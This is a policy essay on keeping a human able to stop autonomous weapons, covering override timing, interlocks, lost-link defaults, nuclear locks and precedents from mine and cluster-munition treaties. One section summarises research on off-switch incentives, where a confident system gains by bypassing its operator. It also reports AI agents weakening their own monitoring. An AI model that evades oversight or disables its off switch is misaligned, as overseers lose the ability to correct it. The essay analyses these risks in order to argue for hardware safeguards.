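A requirement that operators be able to stop an attack "in time" has to specify a number of seconds. The U.S. Department of Defense directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Suppose a munition dives at 50 metres a second and needs 100 metres to pull out, so a command must reach it at least two seconds before impact. If the video takes half a second to reach the operator, she takes 1.5 seconds to react, and her command takes another half second to arrive, the total delay is 2.5 seconds. She therefore cannot save anyone who comes into view less than 4.5 seconds before impact, when the munition is within 225 metres. A treaty could require states to measure this interval for each weapon and could set a maximum.

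Delegation is harder to define than delay, because it can satisfy the wording of a rule that demands human approval. An officer might give a standing approval for every vehicle that matches the profile that day, or approve 40 vehicles with one click. A software agent might press the button for her under rules she wrote a month earlier. In each case a log could accurately record an approval even though nobody had considered the vehicle the munition hit. The rule must therefore specify what one approval covers, how long it lasts and what physical act counts as giving it.

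A person's command must also override the software's conclusion. In *Human-controllable AI*, a general survey, Liu and Xu (2025) argue that letting algorithms overrule human adjustments fundamentally undermines control. An override system would not meet this requirement if the munition weighed an abort command against its confidence in the target.

Updates create a conflict within existing policy. The Pentagon's directive calls for tests after each change to confirm that critical safety features still work as before, but it also calls for armed forces to be able to reprogram a weapon's algorithms rapidly to correct unintended behaviour. Under Pentagon software guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That person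 could still approve a change that removes the override. A treaty would have to forbid removing it, and engineers could make compliance easier by keeping the override out of the software they expect to change.

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS says states should provide understandable interfaces and train people in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. An interface can be easy to understand and still omit the decisive fact, as the reviewers of the Minab strike found. A useful record would therefore keep the image and the intelligence summary the operator saw, as well as the button she pressed. An investigator could then tell a careless approval from a reasonable one based on bad information.

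Drafters might want to combine the properties into a single score. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) does this for weapons that attack computer networks. It rates how well a state can understand, override and audit the weapon and predict its targets, and how much time the state has to intervene. A weapon gets 0 for override if it has no way to abort, 0.5 if the abort relies on a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. A full score for audit requires logs that a body outside the unit can review.

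These anchors would suit a munition quite well, since 0.5 describes almost any weapon that relies on a radio link. But adding the ratings up can hide a weak override. With the illustrative weights from Nayak and colleagues, a weapon that scores 0.6 for override and full marks for everything else reaches 0.88, just above the pass mark of 0.875 for one type of target. They therefore require a separate check of each component. A treaty would need the same rule, because a complete log does not help the people in a lorry if nobody could stop the attack on it.

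### How the chances multiply

For an abort to prevent a mistaken attack, four things have to go right in turn. The link has to carry the picture to the operator and her command back. She has to notice in time that the munition has chosen a vehicle, and then judge correctly whether it is a lawful target. Finally, the munition has to carry out the command. If these steps have illustrative chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, each assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that the abort works is

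*0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.64*

The abort would stop about 64% of mistaken attacks, even though each step works at least 80% of the time. Making the munition respond perfectly to commands, for example with better receivers, would raise the figure only to 65%. Increasing the operator's chance of noticing a mistake from 80% to 95%, perhaps by giving each operator fewer munitions to watch, would raise it to 76%.

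With an approval gate, the weapon attacks only if the operator approves. A mistaken attack goes ahead only if the link works, the operator attends to the request, she wrongly approves it and the munition carries out the command. The chance is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.99, or about 7%. But a lawful attack is also blocked if the link fails, the operator misses the request or wrongly rejects it, or the munition fails to carry out the command.

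| Type of veto | Mistaken attacks stopped | Lawful attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | 64% | 93% |
| Approval gate | 93% | 64% |

The same failures of equipment and attention can let mistaken attacks go ahead under an abort and hold back lawful attacks under a gate. This is why armed forces and campaigners can want opposite rules for the same technology. The revised American targeting doctrine moves towards the arrangement in the first row of the table, and away from current systems "in which a human initiates actions", as NDTV quotes it.

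The calculation that the gate stops 93% of mistaken attacks assumes that an operator leaves a request unanswered if she has not looked at it. If she approves such requests out of habit, the gate stops only 75%. The calculation also leaves out faults in the gate itself, which could let the munition attack without approval.

Aborts are less dependable when an officer has to stop several munitions at once. If an officer has to abort three attacks and each abort succeeds or fails independently, all three succeed only 26% of the time. In practice the aborts would probably fail together, because one jammer can cut every link. The officer would then stop all three attacks or none more often than if the failures were independent.

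### Designs and what they leave open

Engineers can build several kinds of protection into a weapon, and most of them secure only one or two of the eight properties.

The most useful safeguard is probably an interlock, a simple device between the target-recognition software and the warhead. The software usually learns from examples, so its designers cannot be sure how it will classify an unfamiliar lorry. The interlock, which does no classifying, keeps the warhead unarmed until it receives the right signal, regardless of the software's confidence score or any changes an update has made to the software.

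Nuclear engineers have worked this way for decades. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) describes how Sandia National Laboratories designs the safety systems of American nuclear weapons. Sandia calls for several independent safety subsystems that are passive, fail-safe and verifiable, with as few safety-critical features as possible. An interlock also has to be placed where it cannot be bypassed. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin studied the locks on nuclear weapons from public sources, and his *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004) sums up the lesson for access control as "find the One True Mandatory Path — and block it". If a munition has two ways to set off its warhead, an interlock on one of them does not prevent detonation through the other.

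A simple device is also much easier to test than learned software. To show with 95% confidence that a device fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. They can run those trials on a workbench if the device is a switch, but for learned software they would have to cover changes in weather, light, camouflage and traffic, and then repeat the trials after every update.

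An interlock cannot ensure that the person who sends the signal has made a sound judgement. It also does not stop the munition from flying, and several kilograms of metal and batteries can kill someone even if the warhead does not explode. To abort an attack after the warhead is armed, the interlock must be able to disarm it.

A **runtime monitor** is a separate program that compares what the weapon is about to do with fixed limits. It can keep a munition inside its search box, end the search after 20 minutes or block a fourth attack when the limit is three. It enforces these limits even if the recognition software behaves unpredictably, but it needs reliable information about position and time. It also cannot detect a misidentified target, so if the software classifies a milk lorry inside the box as an army truck, the attack can still pass every check.

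Approvals that expire prevent one decision from becoming standing permission to attack. Each approval names a target, a place and a time limit, and works once. If approvals lasted five minutes, a swarm sent after a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier would need new approval on arrival before hunting the scattered tanks. The right time limit is a matter of judgement. A ten-second limit would cancel many lawful attacks in mid-dive, but after an hour a targeted lorry could be 60 kilometres away with different people in it. Expiry also does not stop an operator from renewing every request without looking.

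**Authenticated commands** protect against impostors. The operator's control unit adds a code calculated from the message and a secret key, and the munition rejects any command whose code is wrong or out of date. As long as the army protects the keys, this stops unauthorised people from issuing commands and the munition from accepting false ones. It does not ensure that a command arrives, and it cannot show that a person sent the command, because a program can also hold the key.

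American nuclear weapons contain a safeguard against that kind of substitution. One of their two independent electrical barriers opens only on a signal that indicates human intent. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, designers may not store that signal in the weapon, and a person has to enter it. A treaty could likewise require a physical control that no software can operate. But a tired officer might still press the control whenever a software agent prompted them to.

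The two-person rule guards against a single bad or mistaken decision. Wherever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, at least two certified people must be present, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. For an autonomous weapon, the rule should require two people to approve an attack but let either one abort it, which gives the best protection. In the example above, one operator notices and correctly judges a mistake 72% of the time. If two people watch independently and either can abort, they stop about 82% of mistaken attacks. If both must agree to abort, they stop only 46%. Requiring a second person doubles the staff, however, and that person adds little if both look at the same misleading picture.

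**Self-neutralisation** makes a weapon harmless without an outside command, for example by disarming the warhead when a timer runs out. Like an interlock or a runtime monitor, it can limit the harm even when the link is lost and the operator has gone. Until the timer runs out, the weapon remains dangerous and acts without human judgement. A device that needs power to disarm the warhead may also fail when the battery does. Sandia's preference for passive features suggests designing the warhead to need power to stay armed, so that it becomes inert when the power runs out.

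### What the weapon does when it loses contact

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. That decision largely determines whether the veto still works when the link is jammed. The Pentagon's directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, so designers are expected to plan for them.

Some existing weapons can continue an attack after losing their data link. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could still pursue a selected target. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the target groups, and the drones could adjust their flight paths and complete the attack after losing the signal. The Turkish Kargu-2's use in Libya is more contested. A 2021 United Nations report described its use against retreating forces without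 a data connection, and some analysts concluded that it was operating fully autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

The table sets out four possible defaults for the two example weapons.

| Default | Loitering munition | Gun on a crewed ship |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | It keeps searching and may attack whatever matches the profile | It keeps firing at whatever it classifies as a missile |
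| Finish only what a person has approved | It completes a dive at an approved lorry and looks for no others | It finishes the burst and then stops |
| Wait | It circles until contact returns or the battery runs low | It tracks objects but holds fire |
| Shut down | It disarms and comes down at a place chosen before launch | The ship loses its last defence |

The munition can shut down after a short wait with relatively little military loss. Suppose 50 munitions lose contact, each has found one vehicle, and the software is wrong 4% of the time. If they carry on, they hit about 48 enemy lorries and 2 civilian ones, and nobody can prevent the two mistakes. If they shut down, they hit nothing, and the attacking army loses 48 successful attacks and perhaps 50 munitions, but none of its soldiers die as a result unless troops nearby were relying on the attack.

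An expiring approval is a compromise. A drone that loses contact just after locking on to a lorry may need another 18 seconds to reach it. If its approval lasts 20 seconds, the drone can complete that attack under jamming but cannot look for another lorry. People near the lorry still bear the risk that something changes in those 18 seconds. A drone that loses contact before anyone has approved a target would circle for, say, two minutes and then shut down.

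A crewed ship is a different case, because the gun's "link" is usually a cable from a control room below deck. The link may fail because a missile has hit the ship and cut the power or killed the crew at the console. More missiles may be on the way, and if the gun stopped firing, everyone aboard could die. If the crew had already switched on automatic mode, it would make sense for the gun to keep firing for a few minutes, only at fast objects heading straight for the ship, and then stop unless someone renewed the order. Sailors would also need a second stop control near the gun, in case it started tracking a rescue helicopter. If the crew had left the gun in manual mode, it should hold fire, since nobody had decided to let it shoot by itself.

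On an uncrewed vessel, the case for letting the gun keep operating after contact is lost is much weaker, because it protects only equipment. The Israeli protection system, for example, reportedly shuts down on uncrewed vehicles when contact is lost. A treaty could therefore set the default for lost contact according to whether people's lives depend on the weapon.

Shutting down on silence complicates the last of the eight properties, because an enemy who cannot imitate the operator's commands can still jam them and so stop the munition. No design can reliably require a person's approval over a radio link and also prevent an enemy from ever blocking the attack. Authentication can guarantee that an enemy never causes an attack. A realistic treaty would require that guarantee and accept that jamming may save some lawful targets.

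### Nuclear locks and the always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons provide the longest experience with locks that enforce a human decision. A permissive action link is a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without entering the right code. Bellovin traces its origin to the weapons the United States stationed with its NATO allies in Europe. By law only the president could authorise their use, and Congress doubted that American control over them was good enough. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered the armed forces to install the locks.

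The military strongly opposed the locks. Officers resented the suggestion that the country could not trust them, and feared that a lock might stop a weapon from working when they needed it. According to Bellovin, the generals dropped their opposition because they could move locked weapons nearer to the front without the danger that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Armies might accept an override on loitering munitions for a similar reason. If a munition does nothing without its owner's commands, an enemy who picks it up cannot easily use it against its owner.

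Insiders have a name for the officers' fear, the "always/never rule", under which a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never detonate otherwise. The two requirements conflict because each barrier against unwanted use can also block a wanted one. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, describes the same tension in whole armed forces. States that let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis keep those weapons ready, but also raise the risk of escalation that neither government intended.

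American designers manage the conflict by setting separate requirements for reliability, the chance that a weapon performs as intended, and safety, which concerns what happens when something goes wrong. In normal conditions, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident, the limit is one in a million before the weapon receives the enabling signals. Designers also include parts that fail early in a fire or crash, so that the weapon is disabled before its protective barrier gives way.

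They learned to do this from accidents. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it. Donnell explains that an accidental drop creates much the same conditions as an intended one, so sensors that detect a fall cannot distinguish between them. They solved this with the signal of human intent, which an accident is extremely unlikely to imitate. Target-recognition software has a comparable limitation, because its confidence may be equally high when it is right and when it is wrong. The evidence that a strike is intended therefore has to come from outside the software.

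None of the 32 accidents that Donnell counts led to even a partial nuclear detonation. Luck may have contributed to that record, because early designers relied on assumptions about damaged weapons that later tests contradicted. Donnell also argues that engineers must build safety in from the start, because no number of destructive tests would cover every possible accident. This is a reason for a treaty to regulate design and development, which the GGE's 2026 report no longer mentions.

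An override on a munition would have to protect against both accidents and unauthorized use, and the two require different safeguards. To prevent accidents, the signal of human intent only has to be one that lightning or a short circuit will not produce, and Bellovin notes that its pattern is not secret. A permissive action link has to stop people from using the weapon without permission, so its code must be secret.

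Good locks also do little if armed forces install them slowly or treat the codes casually. Some American nuclear weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no permissive action links in 1974, twelve years after Kennedy ordered them. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the launch code for American Minuteman missiles was eight zeros until 1977. The US Air Force has denied that anyone ever used such a code to enable a missile. Bellovin (2004) adds in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair's account confuses permissive action links with a separate control system for missiles. If Blair was right about the code, officers who cared most that the missiles would always launch when ordered had reduced a safeguard against unauthorized launch to a formality.

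When the United States offered the Soviet Union the technology in 1971, Soviet officials declined because they preferred to have people watch other people. They divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer. This could work for a few thousand closely guarded warheads. An army that launches hundreds of munitions a day could not assign three officials to each one, so it would depend more on technical locks.

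The nuclear lock also covers only part of what a veto throughout an attack would need. It requires approval before launch but cannot recall a ballistic missile afterwards. One code can unlock a whole group of weapons, which on a munition would amount to bulk approval. War on the Rocks describes the locks as a barrier against use before the president authorises it, and warns that control becomes harder after a first limited strike, when commanders need flexibility. The safety requirements are also far stricter than a munition needs. If an operator misjudges one vehicle in ten, an interlock that fails once in 1,000 uses adds very little to the total risk.

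The two example weapons need different balances between "always" and "never". For a munition, "never without a person" can take priority. For a ship's gun, "always" matters more once an officer has switched on automatic mode. The Pentagon's directive takes an intermediate position for all such weapons. It tells designers to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels, but says this does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

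### When a learning system has reason to accept being stopped

An interlock limits what the software can do without changing its goal. AI safety researchers have also asked whether a machine that pursues a goal has any reason to leave its off switch alone. This question hardly arises for a program that only compares images with a target profile, but it matters more for systems that learn from experience or plan several steps ahead.

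Interruptions can distort what a system learns. Suppose an army trains a munition's software in exercises and rewards it for each successful attack, but a safety officer aborts whenever the munition approaches a village. The software may learn that flying near the village earns no reward, or that an early, hasty attack earns more than a later one that the officer might stop. In the second case, the training would have unintentionally taught it to attack before the officer can abort.

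In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed how to avoid this. They treated an interruption as a temporary, forced change in the system's behaviour. Some learning methods, called off-policy methods, estimate the value of the best available action regardless of which action the system took. If interruptions do not happen too often, such a method learns the same behaviour as it would without them. This guarantees that practice aborts do not teach the software to avoid aborts, though the weapon could still fail to obey one.

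Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied the decision to obey. In their model a robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, in which case the human can let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's incentive to wait is

*expected value of waiting − expected value of the better alternative*

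where the alternatives are acting at once and switching off. If this number is positive, the robot does better by leaving the off switch in human hands.

In an example with invented values, the munition's software scores a strike on an army lorry at 10, a strike on refugees at −50, and no strike at 0. It estimates a 90% chance that the vehicle belongs to the army. Attacking at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the operator never makes a mistake, waiting for her decision has an expected value of 9, because she allows every strike on the army and stops every strike on refugees.

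| Software's confidence in the target | Operator | Attack at once | Wait for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Never wrong | 4 | 9 |
| 90% | Wrong 10% of the time | 4 | 7.6 |
| 90% | Decides by tossing a coin | 4 | 2 |
| 99.9% | Wrong 10% of the time | 9.94 | 8.99 |

In the first two rows the software gains by waiting. In the last two it would score higher by bypassing the operator, either because her decisions carry no information or because its own estimate is already almost certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational human, and that it gains whenever it assigns some probability to its plan being good and some to its being bad. With a fallible human, the incentive depends on how uncertain the robot's estimate is and how closely the human's choices follow what is good for her. They give the example of a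 self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where there is good reason not to give the child an off switch.

The result is less reassuring for weapons than it first appears. A veto is most valuable when the software is very confident and wrong, as when it calculates a 99.9% chance that a milk lorry is an army truck. In the model, that is also when the software has the least reason to wait. Tired or hurried operators add to the problem, because a system that learned how often they err would have reason to discount their commands.

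Designers cannot solve this by making the software as uncertain as possible. In the model, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less useful. *The Off-Switch Game* also finds that this loss in usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly finds that a robot that is too unsure keeps asking and becomes inefficient. If a munition asked its operators about too many trivial things, an army would soon turn the questions off.

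The model also covers only one decision, and it treats the human as the robot's only source of information about what is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have an incentive to disable the switch, gather more information and then decide for itself. A munition with cameras, maps and intelligence reports has many other sources. The model assumes that the robot aims to benefit the human, but a weapon trained to maximise hits has a narrower aim.

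Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier proposed making a system indifferent to its off switch by adjusting its goal so that being switched off counts for as much as carrying on. Such a system has no incentive to resist being switched off, but also none to keep the switch working. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best this approach achieves is a robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

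The concern is no longer purely theoretical, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its AI agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work. Training a system to accept interruption is a worthwhile extra layer, but it would be unwise for a treaty to depend on it, because the guarantee no longer holds when the software is overconfident or its goal is wrong. A hardware rule is easier to state and test. It would require that the software that selects targets have no means of changing the interlock, the log or the keys that authorise commands.

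## What earlier weapons treaties required

Treaties have regulated the mechanisms inside weapons for more than a century. Most of these rules require a weapon to disable itself after a certain time, and one treaty effectively allows a type of munition only if a person fires it. No weapons treaty yet requires that a person be able to call off an attack up to the moment of impact.

### An hour for a drifting mine

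During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid sea mines that exploded on contact. Some broke loose and kept sinking merchant ships after the war. Governments responded in 1907 with Hague Convention VIII. Its preamble, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, says that banning such mines was impossible at the time, so the convention regulates how navies build and use them. It forbids drifting mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed.

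The 1907 rule on drifting mines works like a lost-link default, because its one-hour limit starts when human control ends. An hour would be far too long for a loitering munition. In that time, a mine in a two-knot current drifts less than 4 kilometres, while the munition in the earlier worked example searches 50 square kilometres and makes one wrong match on average. Drafters could keep the form of the rule and shorten the limit to a few minutes.

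The convention does not require anyone to control the mine at all. A crew may drop it overboard and sail away at once, provided that it becomes harmless within an hour.

The 1907 Hague Convention VIII on sea mines has a poor record, mainly because Article 7 applies its rules only if every state fighting in the war is a party. Russia never joined, so the convention did not formally apply to the First World War. Argentina, Bolivia and Chile signed but did not ratify it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, although it has influenced customary law on sea mines.

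A similar escape clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to be narrower. Under the 1907 clause, if one country in a war had not joined the treaty, the others were not bound by it, even when fighting each other.

The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines required navies to convert older mines to meet its rules "as soon as possible", but set no deadline. It also covers only mines that explode on contact, and navies later built mines that react to a ship's magnetic field or sound. A veto rule that referred to radio links or camera guidance could become outdated in the same way.

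### Failure rates for scattered mines

The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) to the CCW sets more exact requirements. It covers mines, booby-traps and similar devices on land. Its strictest technical standard, in the technical annex, applies to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of activated mines of this type may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that makes it inoperable, such as a battery that runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

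If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after a month, and up to 10 may still work after four months. The standard is achievable because either mechanism alone makes a mine safe. If self-destruction fails in 10% of mines, the back-up may fail in 1% of those and still meet the limit of one working mine in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001).

For mines laid by hand, the protocol lets an army choose between these mechanisms and human supervision. Mines without them are lawful inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor to keep civilians out. Mines that throw fragments in one direction do not need the fence for up to 72 hours if they are right beside the unit that laid them and soldiers watch the area. The "and/or" in the GGE's December 2025 draft offered a similar choice for autonomous weapons.

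The protocol also excuses an army from supervising its minefield if enemy action makes this impossible. The same exception would defeat much of the purpose of a veto, because an operator is most likely to lose control when the enemy jams communications. A treaty on autonomous weapons would need the opposite rule, requiring a weapon to stop if the enemy cuts it off from its supervisor.

States could postpone the self-destruct standards for existing mines by up to nine years after the protocol took effect. The Dutch Treaty Database records that Belarus invoked this clause when it joined in 2004. China, Pakistan and Russia also deferred. During the delay, these states only had to minimise their use of non-compliant mines "to the extent feasible" and fit at least one of the two mechanisms to scattered mines. An override rule would raise the same issue of existing stock, since armies already own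 munitions that have no receiver for an abort command.

The protocol entered into force in December 1998 and had 106 parties by July 2025, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. They include the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan. Myanmar, Iran and North Korea have not joined the CCW. The parties report on technical compliance each year and must consult one another about problems, but no outside body tests their mines.

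### What happened when the mines were used

The United States used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, before the protocol set its limits. In 2002 the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, compared the mines' performance with the Pentagon's claims. The Pentagon put the failure rate of the self-destruct mechanism at 0.01%, which implies about 12 duds. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of Kuwait reported finding 1,977 duds.

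Even if there were no others, the failure rate would be 1.7%, nearly 170 times the official figure. The Pentagon disputed the contractor's data, arguing that the contractor's staff might have misidentified some of the ordnance. The contractor did report 746 anti-tank mines of one type, while the Pentagon said it had fired only 432 of that type. But a Pentagon programme manager who visited the operation had judged its techniques and records thorough and accurate, and the Pentagon offered no alternative count.

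The official figure came from a proving ground where testers used almost 67,000 mines over 14 years and found none live afterwards. If battlefields were like the proving ground, this result would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one mine in 22,000 stays live. According to Army manuals, however, the mines are less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces. According to one manual, 2–5% fail to self-destruct as intended. An override could likewise pass on a test range and fail in hilly terrain or under jamming, so its test standard would have to specify the conditions as well as the required reliability.

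The 1,977 duds would not necessarily have broken the later protocol, which would have allowed up to 11,800 of the 118,000 mines to fail to self-destruct. A dud with a flat battery also no longer counts as a working mine, though it could still hurt people. Members of the clearance team said they had seen what they thought were air-dropped mines explode by themselves more than a year after the war.

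The protocol requires such mechanisms on scattered anti-vehicle mines only "to the extent feasible". In March 2026 Iranian state media showed what weapons experts identified as American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment. If the identification is right, the mines had a self-destruct timer. The War Zone's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers* reports that crews can set the timer to four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and that the mechanism does not always work. Until the timer runs out, the mine responds to the magnetic signature of a large vehicle, such as a tank or a bus.

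### Mines that a person has to fire

Many governments considered Amended Protocol II too weak and negotiated the Ottawa Convention of 1997 outside the CCW. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines designed to explode because of a person's "presence, proximity or contact". The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes the ban as covering victim-activated mines.

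The convention does not forbid the same explosive if a soldier sets it off by pressing a button. A party may use a Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, if a soldier fires it, but not if a tripwire does. This is the closest treaty law has come to requiring human approval before a weapon fires. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people uses the same three triggers.

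The American Spider munition lost its ability to fire without a human operator. The United States never joined the Ottawa Convention, but in 2004 it decided to stop using mines that remain active indefinitely. DOT&E's *Spider*, a 2010 assessment by the Pentagon's testing office, describes a field of up to 63 control units, each with up to six small grenade launchers. When someone touches a tripwire, the unit alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. An earlier version also had a "battle override" mode in which the tripwire fired the grenades by itself. Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider* notes that this mode would have conflicted with the convention. The army removed it, and an American programme manager said a person now "has to actually press the button to detonate it", as quoted in Shephard Media's *US Army tests Spider 1A*.

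In a trial in May 2010, soldiers set up the system on time and achieved lethal effects in 15 of 16 missions. Its performance depended on communication between the operator and observers who could see the ground. Each unit is designed to disable itself permanently if someone tampers with it, but 22 of 43 new units did so without any tampering because the software and safety features were so complex. Running 20 units for 60 hours could use up 86 batteries.

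Judging by Spider, a human trigger seems workable in a defensive position, where the weapon stays still and the operator is within about 4 kilometres. It would be harder to keep a human trigger on a munition that flies 50 kilometres through jamming. The trigger also does not guarantee a considered decision. Spider stays outside the Ottawa Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine even if its operator fires at every tripwire alert, including one set off by a child. Other rules of IHL would forbid firing on the child, but the convention does not specify how much the operator must see or how long she must think.

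The same grenades and wires could serve as a lawful munition or a banned mine, depending on whether the battle override mode was on. Similarly, a software setting can determine whether a veto rule would allow Anduril's Altius drone. The rule would have to forbid weapons from having an automatic mode, since a promise to leave it switched off is much easier to break.

### Members, violations and withdrawals

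Members of the Ottawa Convention have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. No state left in the convention's first 26 years, but five neighbours of Russia or its ally Belarus have since withdrawn. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their exits in December 2025. Finland followed on 10 January 2026, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention*, and Poland on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Lebanon joined in 2026, and the convention now has 162 parties. The 35 states outside it include China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Syria and the United States, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*.

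RBC's *Какие страны вышли из конвенции по противопехотным минам* reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, cited his country's long border with Russia, which is not a party to the convention on anti-personnel mines, and said Finland had seen how Russia fights. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, replied that states wrote such treaties mainly for wartime, so keeping them in peace and leaving them when war threatens undermines the law. This may not convince a country facing a larger army, but Türk's point applies especially to a human veto, because a veto has hardly any function in peacetime.

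Ukraine is still a party but says it has suspended the convention during its war with Russia. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the convention does not allow suspension, Global Rift reports. The annual Landmine Monitor for 2026 found that Ukraine was producing and using anti-personnel mines, including some that it 3D-printed or dropped from drones, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The Monitor also recorded unconfirmed reports of mine use on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, both parties to the convention.

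Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Myanmar and Syria, both outside the Mine Ban Convention, accounted for half of them. The total is a poor measure of compliance because it includes casualties from old mines and unexploded shells, and Afghanistan, a party to the convention, had almost 500 casualties. But most of the armies that recently laid mines belong to states that never accepted the ban. A veto treaty would probably have the same pattern, with good compliance among states that had little wish to use autonomous weapons.

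A country that leaves the mine ban treaty needs time to rebuild its arsenal. Poland wants almost 15 million mines, and production may start in late 2026. Finland plans to produce one million from 2028, about two years after it left the treaty. If a weapon's human approval step existed only in software, an army could switch it off the day its country's withdrawal took effect. A step built into the hardware would take longer to remove, which would give other governments more warning and the withdrawing state more time to reconsider.

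### Cluster munitions that choose a target

A cluster munition scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many do not explode on landing and later kill civilians, as mines do. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans these weapons but exempts a munition that meets all of the following conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms;
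- each can detect and attack a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it if self-destruction fails.

The third condition requires a form of autonomy. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, for example, releases two submunitions that scan the ground for armoured vehicles as they descend. Each submunition fires if it finds one and destroys itself if it doesn't. Nobody approves the individual vehicle or can call the submunition back. The treaty treats machine targeting as a safeguard because a submunition that looks for a tank is less dangerous to civilians than one that explodes wherever it lands.

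This precedent favors limits on autonomous weapons over a human veto. The submunition searches a small patch of ground for a few seconds, after someone has chosen to fire there. Drafters would have to decide whether a treaty on autonomous weapons covers it. A rule requiring that a human be able to abort the attack until impact would forbid a weapon that states deliberately left lawful in an existing humanitarian treaty.

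The drafters also avoided setting a permitted failure rate. Submunition failures in the Gulf War are one reason to distrust such a limit. The Pentagon had expected 2–4% of its submunitions to fail, but the GAO cites an army estimate of 8% overall and another document that put the M77 submunition's failure rate at 10–20%. One rocket carried 644 M77s, so at that rate it would have left between 64 and 129 duds. Inspectors also cannot determine a failure rate by examining a shell, whereas they can count and weigh submunitions.

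The United States set a numerical limit on cluster munition failures, but only as national policy. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026), the US government decided in 2008 that from 2019 it would stop using those with a failure rate above 1%, but it shelved the rule in 2017, before it had taken full effect. It later sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. Reports in February 2026 described a Pentagon deal worth at least $210 million to buy more from an Israeli state-owned manufacturer, apparently of a type that is supposed to be more reliable.

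More than 100 states have joined the convention. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Ukraine, Poland and Finland have not, and Lithuania left in March 2025. Monitors had reported no use by a member up to that year. The American deliveries to Ukraine passed through Germany, a member, and the convention forbids members to assist anyone in prohibited acts.

### Blinding lasers

The CCW's Protocol IV, adopted in 1995, bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies had not yet brought such weapons into general use, although a Chinese company was offering one for sale and the US Army was developing another, which it cancelled in October 1995. More than 100 states have joined the protocol, including the United States, Russia and China, but Iran and North Korea have not. The protocol has no inspections, but there is no well-documented case of an army using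 a purpose-built blinding laser in combat since it took effect in 1998.

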